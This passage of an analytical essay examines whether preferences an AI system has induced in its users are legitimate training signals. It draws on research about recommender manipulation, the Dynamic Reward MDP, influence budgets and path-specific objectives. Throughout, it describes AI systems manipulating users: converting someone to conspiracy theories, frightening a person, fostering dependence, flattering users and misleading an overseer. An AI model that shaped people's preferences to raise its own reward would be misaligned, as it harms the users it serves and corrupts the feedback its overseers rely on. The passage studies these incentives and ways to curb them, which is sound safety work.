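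Acting on an earlier preference also doesn't guarantee that the preference will last. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will come to hate the life. The assistant would then have done what he originally wanted but left him miserable by his new standards.

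A compromise is to follow the natural path, giving people what they would want by now if the system had not acted. This leaves room for growth, since Charlie might have outgrown his habits anyway, and it removes the company's influence. But natural paths can be bad, because they include the effects of advertising, bad company and addiction. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing course contains serious harm, such as addiction or discrimination. The rule also excludes every improvement that a system brings about, including the ones people use it for. And it puts what a user would have wanted above what she wants now. If she is told that she would have preferred frankness had the system not acted, she may reasonably reply that her actual preference should count.

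### The same numbers for good and bad influence

Carroll and colleagues argue that a description of someone's preferences before and after a change may not be enough to show whether the change was acceptable. They compare two stories. In one, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would want to if he became a believer. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She is tired and doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised she is glad of it, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The same rewards describe both stories:

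| The person's preferences | Reward if the system does nothing | Reward if it influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Changed | −100 | 100 |

In both stories, influence puts the person in the changed state, and doing nothing returns them to the original one. Suppose a system adds up the person's reward at each step, judged by their preferences at that step. Over three steps, constant influence gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing gives 30. The system will therefore influence both Bob and Diana, whereas a system that follows only their original preferences will leave both alone. Many people would want to protect Bob and nudge Diana, but no rule based only on these numbers can do both.

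One objection is that the numbers omit relevant facts, such as that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. Their argument also relies on the intuition that Diana's energised self is the better judge, and they acknowledge that overriding a tired person's wish to be left alone may be paternalistic. Still, the example shows why rules based on present, past or natural preferences each fail in some cases, because they specify whose preferences to follow without accounting for how those preferences came about.

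### How the change came about

Another approach is to judge the process that induced the preference. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) collects philosophers' and computer scientists' objections to influence and sorts them into five groups, whose initials form the framework's name. The examples in the last column apply the framework to the reassuring assistant.

| Concern | Influence may be wrong if... | How the assistant might fail |
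|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | the person is not fully aware of the intention behind it or the means | Users don't know that training on ratings made it more comforting |
| Harm | it causes harm | A user ignores a symptom that it played down |
| Agency | it removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, lacks consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist | It flatters people and has no frank setting |
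| Privacy | it breaks an understanding about personal information or forms part of mass surveillance | It uses remembered confidences to work out what will please |
| Exogeneity | it serves outside interests instead of the person's own, or gives one group power over another | Comfort keeps people paying for a subscription |

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues regard influence as acceptable unless something about it makes it wrong. This correctly allows ordinary persuasion and teaching, but their list of features that can make influence wrong does not work as a checklist, because none of them does so in every case. For example, a robot that helps patients recover from brain injuries may do them good by hiding their true progress. The framework also does not weight these features, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about an assistant and still disagree about whether its influence is acceptable.

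Secrecy matters especially here because it affects the preference as well as the act of influencing. Franklin and colleagues summarise the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious influence interferes with autonomy, because people who are unaware of the process that changed them cannot correctly understand why they have the preference. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, but learning and deliberately working on one's own character are fine. The argument also explains what is wrong with the fox's preference. The fox believes it dislikes the grapes for their taste, but it dislikes them because they are out of reach. A person who decided to want fewer luxuries, and knew why, would not be making that mistake.

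Taken strictly, Colburn's condition would disqualify many preferences, since few people know where their taste in music or humour came from. A milder version would require only that people be told what influenced them. If the company explained in December that a year with the assistant had probably made users fonder of reassurance, those who still wanted it would at least know why. Their preference would then be a more legitimate signal than before, though the explanation might come too late to undo the influence.

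Ammann puts more weight on control, and considers a change more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who learns to love jazz by going to concerts meets this standard, unlike someone who learns to love it under a cult's coercive techniques. A person whose recommender has filled their evenings with jazz videos is somewhere in between. Most users of an assistant probably are too, because they open the app freely but may not notice a gradual change in themselves, which would make it hard to stop.

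Choices alone are weak evidence of whether an induced preference is legitimate. In the study of kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues found that some people's answers changed because they came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired of answering 60 questions a session. The researchers think a system should follow changes that come from working out what matters and ignore those that come from tiredness, but say that methods based on choices are poor at telling them apart.

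Judging the process is also not enough, because even if the company wronged its users by influencing them, it doesn't follow that it may now ignore what they want. In contract law, when one party tricks another into signing, the victim can usually cancel the agreement or keep it, but the trickster cannot. By analogy, a company that has manipulated a user should not be able to use her approval as a defence or train its product on it, but she may still insist on the preference as her own. A bad process would then weaken the company's claim to rely on the preference more than it weakens hers.

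### Letting the person decide

Perhaps the person should judge the change. Kanwal and Tran express one version of this idea as a constraint. Let τ stand for everything that happened between the person and the system, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. The constraint limits how dissatisfied the person is on looking back:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

D is high if the person, judging by her final standards, would rather things had gone differently, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Unlike a veto for earlier preferences, this test lets people discover that a change was good for them. It also leaves that judgment to them rather than to a company or a philosopher.

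But the system may have shaped θ_T. If Bob has become a committed conspiracy theorist, he will be grateful for the videos that converted him. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking again doesn't necessarily help, because someone in his position may just repeat that they want to stay as they are. A system can pass this test more easily if it changes people more completely.

This circularity weakens endorsement as evidence but doesn't always make it worthless. Suppose that good and bad changes are equally likely, and that 90% of people endorse a good change and 20% endorse a bad one. A person's endorsement then raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to 82%. If the system also influences what people endorse, so that 80% endorse a bad change, the probability rises only to 53%. Regret is more informative in that case. It lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, because 10%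 of people regret a good change and 20% regret a bad one. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry is likely to hold wherever a system leads people to approve of its influence on them. A company should therefore take regret seriously even when it is rare, like that of the Claude users who disowned the messages they had sent.

One could also ask people before the change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that doing so requires knowing people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on good food. This person would welcome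 a recommender that gave them a taste for mushrooms.

People also care about how their preferences change, and Franklin and colleagues call these wishes preference-change preferences. A man who wants to enjoy exercise might accept a patient coach but not subliminal messages, even if both would work. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. This would require much better predictions than anyone can make now, but asking permission would help in Diana's case. If she had told the trainer on a good day that she wanted nudges when she was tired, the trainer would have a reason to nudge her that the conspiracy system lacks. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, and that letting people evaluate the changes themselves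 might capture legitimacy better.

Meta-preferences also have limits. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a vague wish to be tougher is a weak reason to refuse comfort to someone in distress. People may also be unable to judge some changes in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, which change what a person fundamentally cares about. Becoming a parent is a standard example, and Ashton and Franklin mention chronic illness. People have little idea before such an experience what they will value afterwards, and they may change their minds about whether the change is worthwhile. Confiding in an assistant for a year is a milder experience for most people, but someone who has never done so may not know what they are agreeing to.

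Meta-preferences are subject to the same circularity. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences in ways the new meta-preferences endorse. They think this may be harder because meta-preferences are more stable, but they leave open how hard it would be. Appealing to preferences about meta-preferences doesn't solve the problem, because a system could influence those too.

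The company can check users' endorsement against standards that the system has not shaped, such as users' wishes from before they used it, the judgement of people who have never used it (if the company can find them), and facts. If users like reassuring medical answers because they think those answers are more accurate, the company can check whether they are. Kanwal and Tran propose a separate constraint that a system should not worsen factual errors on which people's preferences depend. None of these standards is complete. Earlier wishes may be mistaken, outsiders may not understand what users have gained, and facts do not determine how much comfort a person should want. But when users' endorsement conflicts with all three, the company has good reason to distrust it.

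### Limiting the amount of influence

Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit on how far a system may change people, which does not require anyone to decide whether each change is welcome. Their constraint compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each time t, it measures the distance d between the preferences expected under each:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀])

A policy is admissible only if it keeps within a total budget B and a limit δ_max:

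Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Suppose the assistant's influence grows by 1.5 percentage points a month, reaching 18 points after a year. The monthly distances add up to 117, so this would fit within a budget of 120. If the assistant moved people by 18 points in the first month and kept them there, the total would be 216, which exceeds the budget. Changes therefore use up more of the budget the earlier they happen and the longer they last. Even a permanent change of one point would exhaust it in ten years.

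The other limit, δ_max, restricts how far people may be from the baseline at any moment, however slowly they got there, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With δ_max at 10, the gradual assistant would break the rule in the seventh month, when the distance reached 10.5 points. To limit speed, the company would have to cap the difference between Δ(t) and Δ(t − 1).

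A budget avoids much of the circularity, because a person's approval doesn't reduce the measured distance. It also limits the damage if the company has misjudged which influence is good. But it restricts influence that people want as much as influence they would hate. If the company averages over its users, opposite changes can cancel out. An assistant that moved half its users 20 points towards reassurance and the other half 20 points away from it would appear to have no effect. The measured distance also depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran acknowledge is a moral choice as well as a technical one. They offer the budget as one of five constraints to use together. It makes sense as a safeguard alongside a test of legitimacy, but staying within the budget doesn't make a preference legitimate.

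### A tutor, an assistant and a withdrawal

Consider a student who dislikes mathematics and starts working with an AI tutor. A year later she enjoys the subject and asks for harder problems. Like the reassuring assistant's users, she has acquired her preference from the system that now receives her feedback. Here is how the tests apply to each case:

| What decides | The student's taste for mathematics | The users' taste for reassurance |
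|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Accept | Accept |
| A veto for earlier preferences | Reject | Reject for those who changed |
| The natural path | Reject | Reject |
| The process | Probably accept, if the tutor was open about its aims and taught by explaining | Doubtful, if users did not know what was happening and the change mainly helped the company |
| Later endorsement | Accept if she is glad | Accept if they are glad |
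| Earlier wishes about being changed | Accept if she had hoped to like mathematics | Probably reject, unless they had hoped to become gentler with themselves |
| A budget | Depends on whether the baseline is a human tutor or no tutor | Depends on whether the baseline is a rival assistant or none |

Most people would accept the student's new taste more readily than the users'. The tests based on present preferences, vetoes and natural paths give the same result in both cases, and so does the endorsement test if everyone is happy with their new taste. Only the tests based on the process of change and on people's earlier wishes about being changed clearly support the common judgement. This is a reason to give those two tests the most weight, but it is not conclusive, because the common judgement could be a prejudice in favour of education.

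Changing the process in each example while keeping the subject the same suggests that it is not only prejudice. Suppose the tutor keeps the student subscribed by praising everything she does, and she comes to love easy problems that teach her nothing. Her preference then looks no better than the taste for flattery. Or suppose a company offers grieving people an openly comforting assistant, tells them that it may make them want more comfort, and lets them switch to a franker version at any time. If they come to prefer reassurance, that preference seems legitimate.

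Earlier wishes are less decisive than the table suggests. Many students start mathematics reluctantly, with no hope of liking it, and are grateful later. Their gratitude is endorsement after the fact, which a system can manufacture. It is credible here because other evidence supports it. The student can solve problems she couldn't solve before, her teachers can see the improvement, and she can stop using the tutor without losing interest in mathematics. A user who prefers reassurance may have no comparable evidence, although better sleep or fewer quarrels would count.

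Now suppose the company withdraws the reassuring assistant and many of its users demand it back. Their demand is strong evidence that they want it, and they know what it was like to rely on it, which the company's staff may not. But those who protest are probably the most attached, and users who are relieved or indifferent have little reason to write in. Also, like the sadness that users felt near the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, a demand made in the first days may be more a reaction to the loss than a settled preference.

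The company could ask the same people again after three months with a franker assistant, when they could compare the two. If they still preferred the more reassuring one, that preference would have a much stronger claim than the original protest. In the meantime, the company owes them something whether or not their preference is legitimate, because it encouraged them to rely on a product and then took it away. It could give them notice, let them keep their records or restore access for a while. None of this would require training the next assistant to be as reassuring as the last one.

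## What should the learner do with feedback it has influenced?

Training maximises a single number. Even after a company has judged which induced preferences are legitimate, it must decide whose ratings go into that number, and every choice favours one version of the user over another. The most promising approach is to answer people according to what they want now, without rewarding the assistant for having made them want it. This works in small simulations, but nobody has shown that it works reliably with real people.

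### A model in which the reward can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP is:

M = (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

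S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of states the person can be in. T gives the probability that an action moves the world and the person to given new states. R_θ, the reward function of a person in state θ, can score any step, including one that happens while the person is in a different state. For example, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, can say how he would want a system to treat him if he came to believe them.

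If one policy is best according to every state in Θ, the designers can use it. Otherwise they must choose a rule for scoring a whole history of steps. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such rule turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, so the hard part is choosing the rule. They compare eight possible rules.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What influence it rewards | Where it fails |
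|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Making people easier to please | Accepts a short-term cost to convert someone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Anything that wins approval by the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeping people as they were, or changing them to get what they first wanted | Locks preferences in and can leave people miserable |
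| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Whatever those preferences favour | Gives up improvements on the natural path and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the policy must not alter the natural path | None | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait | Misses later costs and makes the system less capable |
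| Privileged reward | Those of one state that the designers consider correct | Whatever that state favours | Someone has to pick the state |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | Only influence that none of them thinks worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Existing methods resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender for long-term engagement is close to optimizing real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to optimizing final reward, because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

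### When influence pays

Judged by his preferences at the time, Bob rates the first step of influence at −100, each later one at 100 and each step of inaction at 10. Under real-time reward, the totals over H steps are:

always influence: −100 + 100(H − 1)

never influence: 10H

Influence yields less total reward than no influence over one step (−100 against 10) and over two (0 against 20). From three steps on it yields more, and the gap keeps growing.

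A stronger objection from Bob would only delay the point at which influence gives the higher total reward. If he rated the first step at −1,000, that point would be the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough. One could let the original Bob's objection grow with the horizon, but the converted Bob could then raise his ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

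Under real-time reward, shortening the system's planning horizon protects Bob, but it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a high rating now but disillusions users later, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Under final reward, the system converts Bob even with a horizon of one step, because once converted, he approves of the step that converted him.

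An assistant trained on a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Derek, for example, wants to be a poet but would hate the life. The assistant scores well whenever he is writing poetry, so it pushes him into the life and keeps him there, even though he now rates each step at −10. The change in Derek is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. Natural-shifts reward leads to the same result, because without the assistant Derek would go on longing to be a poet, but an assistant trained on real-time reward would leave him alone.

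ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable, was designed to avoid harming any version of the person. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect, judged from state θ. The policy is acceptable only if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

The rule then discards any acceptable policy that another acceptable policy beats from some state without losing from any.

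If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories in just one of three steps, its policy scores 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 by his original preferences. Inaction scores 30, so the rule forbids the policy. The rule also forbids nudging Diana, the tired woman who would be glad of the exercise afterwards. A policy must be acceptable in every possible state of the user's preferences, so a longer list of states leaves fewer acceptable policies. An assistant that reassures a user would have to satisfy even a version of that user who had come to find reassurance worse than no answer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system.

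Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, which makes the rule trivial. Their objection is slightly too strong, because the second step discards inaction whenever something better passes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD selects this policy. Because the rule is based on ratings and not on how the system influences people, it can be too strict about a welcome nudge and still allow the system to frighten someone.

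### Five ways to use December's ratings

In the two-panel example, support for the reassuring answer began at 40%. It ended at 58% in the open feedback, 52% on the exposed panel and 43% on the unexposed panel. The company could train on any of these, or on a compromise that gives half weight to the induced change, which is the nine-point difference between the panels.

Small differences between these targets can produce large differences in behaviour. Suppose the previous assistant gave frank and reassuring answers equally often, and let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. If people prefer the reassuring answer a share p of the time, the best policy under the Bradley-Terry model has these odds of giving it:

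odds of a reassuring answer = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The third column below uses β = 0.1.

| Response | Target | Reassuring answers given | What it assumes | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the open feedback | 58% | 96% | Every rating is honest and induced preferences count in full | Honest users, whose ratings compete with false ones |
| Remove corruption only | 52% | 69% | Induced preferences count in full | New users, who inherit tastes the assistant created in others |
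| Give induced change half weight | 47.5% | 27% | Induced preferences deserve half as much authority as others | Partly new users, and partly changed users with good reasons for their new taste |
| Reconstruct the natural path | 43% | 6% | The unexposed panel shows what users would have wanted | People whom the assistant changed in ways they welcome |
| Freeze January's preferences | 40% | 2% | No change since January should count | People who changed for their own reasons, such as losing a job |

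The targets span 18 points, but the resulting assistants range from almost always frank to almost always reassuring, depending mostly on which side of 50% the target falls. If induced change has weight w, the target is 43 + 9w, which passes 50% when w is about 0.78. A company that picked a weight of 0.5 because it sounded moderate would in effect have chosen a frank default.

Training can also magnify sampling error. With 480 people on the exposed panel, a result of 52% is compatible with a true share of about 47.5% to 56.5%, so the company could not be sure that a majority of its users wanted reassurance. A heavier penalty reduces this effect, and at β = 1 the assistant would give reassuring answers in exactly the target proportions.

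Freezing the learner's target is different from freezing the person. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study the second. They represent a person's preferences p and an item q as vectors of length 1, whose product p · q measures liking on a scale from −1 to 1. Each recommendation moves the person towards an item they like and away from one they dislike:

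new p is proportional to p + η(p · q)q

With η = 0.1, showing someone the same item 20 times raises their liking for it from 0.5 to 0.97. Pleasing people is therefore easy in this model, and Dean and Morgenstern study the harder task of leaving preferences unchanged. If the catalogue is varied enough, the recommender can choose a mix of items that keeps preferences close to where they began.

In the model, only recommendations change users' preferences, so a user whose preferences stay the same has not been influenced. Real users' preferences also change for other reasons, so keeping them the same can itself be a form of influence.

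### Penalising induced change

In 2022, before they introduced the Dynamic Reward MDP, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating a recommender's influence in advance and penalising it during training. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it predicts how their preferences will move. Nobody observes preferences directly, so the method also assumes a rule for how preferences produce choices.
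2. Use this model to simulate people's preferences under a new recommender.
3. Choose "safe" preferences for comparison. The researchers used people's initial preferences and those they would have developed under random recommendations.
4. Train the recommender to show content that suits people's actual preferences and both sets of safe ones.

If r is how well the recommended content suits given preferences, the score at each step is:

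r(actual preferences) + ν₁ r(initial preferences) + ν₂ r(preferences under random recommendations)

The researchers gave the three terms equal weight and tested the method on simulated users, in an environment built to make manipulation pay.

| Preferences used to judge the content | Ordinary long-term training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
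| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty cost about 30% of engagement. In return, the recommender showed content that people would also have liked had it not changed them.

These results relied on the simulated users' true dynamics, which no company has. When the researchers instead trained an unpenalised recommender on the learned model, that model estimated the recommender's total on the three measures at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher. It could therefore help a company choose between two assistants, but it might badly underestimate the harm from either. It would also learn little from records in which, for example, the most anxious users always received the most reassurance.

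Instead of learning a model of how preferences change, the learner could use a ready-made one from psychology or from research on how opinions spread. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes these two approaches. A ready-made model requires less data, but a general theory of opinion may not describe a particular assistant's users.

The baseline is also a problem, because random answers make little sense for an assistant. A post on the forum LessWrong, *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, considers applying the method to systems that learn from human feedback and notes that many tasks have no obvious safe baseline. It also objects that the penalty discourages benign changes, such as when someone doubts an exotic recipe and then loves the dish.

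The penalty also fails to measure how much people's preferences have changed. A recommender could change someone's preferences and incur no penalty if it then showed only items the person would have liked both before and after the change. Even when there is a penalty, a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh it. Kanwal and Tran's constraints avoid this second problem because no gain in reward makes a forbidden policy admissible.

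The LessWrong post suggests letting a person judge the simulated change in a user's preferences. A reviewer could learn that videos had radicalised a simulated user without having to watch them. This approach would still allow the exotic recipe. However, reviewers would need a way to interpret the model, and their own standards may have shifted as well.

### Serving a preference without rewarding its creation

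A company can respond to a changed preference without counting the change as a success. Suppose two versions of an assistant both find out what each user wants and provide it. Users who want reassurance are easier to please, and 90% of them are satisfied, compared with 70% of those who want frankness. One version has moved its users to 52% in favour of reassurance, while the other has left them at 43%:

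first version: 0.52 × 90 + 0.48 × 70 = 80.4% satisfied

second version: 0.43 × 90 + 0.57 × 70 = 78.6% satisfied

The first version looks better only because it has made more people easy to please. If the company judges both versions on the same mix of users, 43% to 57%, they tie at 78.6%. Epidemiologists similarly adjust death rates for age before comparing two towns. Each user still gets the kind of answer she wants, and the company can still learn from the changed users' ratings how to comfort someone well.

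Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) build this idea into training in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's preferences often are. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on later rewards, except those that come from changing the delicate part. To compute it, the designer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

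Their simplest example is an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path, so it responds to the change without having had a reason to cause it.

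Suppose a user of the assistant would rate frank answers at 6 and reassuring ones at 5. After a month of reassuring answers, she would rate frank ones at 3 and reassuring ones at 9. The company adds up her ratings over two months, assuming that in the second month she gets the kind of answer she then prefers.

| Answers in the first month | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
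| Reassuring | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Frank | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The ordinary objective favours changing her taste. The path-specific objective treats frank answers as the default and scores the second month by the taste she would have had if she had received them, so it favours frankness. If a bereavement leads her to prefer reassurance anyway, the assistant detects this in the second month and reassures her.

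Now suppose she begins by rating reassuring answers at 7 and frank ones at 6. Reassurance still scores higher under the path-specific objective, 7 + 7 against 6 + 7, and a month of reassuring answers still strengthens her preference for them. The assistant therefore changes her preferences even though it has no incentive to do so. Four in ten users already preferred reassurance in January, so this could happen often.

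Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in a simulated recommender whose users, by design, grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training reduced the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed those preferences somewhat. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Preferences about AI may not be stable. The warmer models in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased later demand for AI companionship, although nobody had trained them to do so.

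The method also needs information that experiments cannot supply. To score the first month of reassurance, the designer must combine all its other effects with the tastes of someone who never received it, and no real user is in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify such effects without further assumptions. In practice, a company would have to simulate its users, which brings back the problem of learning an accurate model of their preferences.

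Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. In the recommender test, users' preferences counted as delicate but their loyalty did not, on the grounds that a good service may fairly earn loyalty. With an assistant, loyalty could gradually become dependence. If the company treated preferences as delicate but not beliefs, training could still reward the assistant for misinforming people.

In related work on shutting systems down, *Human Control* (2023) describes "causal indifference", in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to make it more or less likely. The paper treats this as a special case of a path-specific objective. An assistant could similarly prepare for users who want comfort and users who want frankness without trying to change how many want each.

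A system trained this way can still influence its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes removing an incentive, for instance by restricting what a system can affect, from hiding it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on part of the user's state. Path-specific objectives hide the incentive, and it would return if the company then chose between trained versions by their users' actual satisfaction.

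A newer method drops later rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that action will be. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it gains nothing by making a user easier to please next month. It can still gain by flattering the user now or misleading the overseer, and the researchers say the method cannot fix sycophancy within a single answer. It may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

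The overseer's forecast must not depend on what happened after the action. A company would weaken that separation if it regularly retrained the overseer on its users' latest ratings, because those ratings partly result from the assistant's earlier answers.

### Acting on good, partial or missing evidence

Suppose experiments have confirmed that 3 points of the rise are drift, the assistant induced 9, and 6 come from false ratings. The company can delete the false ratings and adapt to the drift for everyone. Users whom the assistant changed can keep getting reassurance if they still want it after the company explains where the taste probably came from. Their ratings can teach the assistant how to reassure people, but should not set the default for new users or count in favour of the version that changed them. The company could relax these limits if users had asked for the change.

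When the company is unsure what caused a change in preferences, it can check whether the answer would affect its decision. If a third of the assistant's influence had spread to the unexposed panel, the natural path would be 38.5% instead of 43%. If layoffs alone would have moved users by 6 points, the natural path would be 46%. A default based on the natural path is frank in all three cases. The default would change only if more than 10 of the 12 points of honest change would have happened anyway.

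If that seems possible, the company should compare the two mistakes it could make. If it treats drift as induced change, some people will get franker answers than they would like, but they can ask for gentler ones, and the next round of training can correct the default. If it treats induced change as drift, the next version will be more reassuring, which may change more users and make the original cause harder to find. This is a reason to assume the change was induced when users can easily ask for gentler answers. The argument is weaker for a service that people turn to in a crisis, when one blunt answer may do harm and the person may not ask again.

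Sometimes the company cannot identify the cause of a preference change, for example when everyone has used similar assistants for years, there is no early baseline, and preferences have levelled off. The same data would then fit a natural path of 43% or 52%, and more ratings of the same kind would not help. Because the company cannot determine the right default from its feedback, someone has to choose one and justify it. They could consider whether the answers are accurate and how users fare after following them, or ask a representative group whose decision the company has agreed to accept.

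Even then, the company can measure its own assistant by putting the same few hundred questions to every new version, and it can refuse to let the share of reassuring answers rise unless someone has decided that it should. Kanwal and Tran separate a system's actions from the way designers structure the interaction, and the company can change that structure without knowing what caused the rise. It might show a frank and a reassuring answer together, or ask which kind the user wants. The company may never explain the earlier rise, but it can start assigning new users to different versions at random so that it can trace the cause of the next change.
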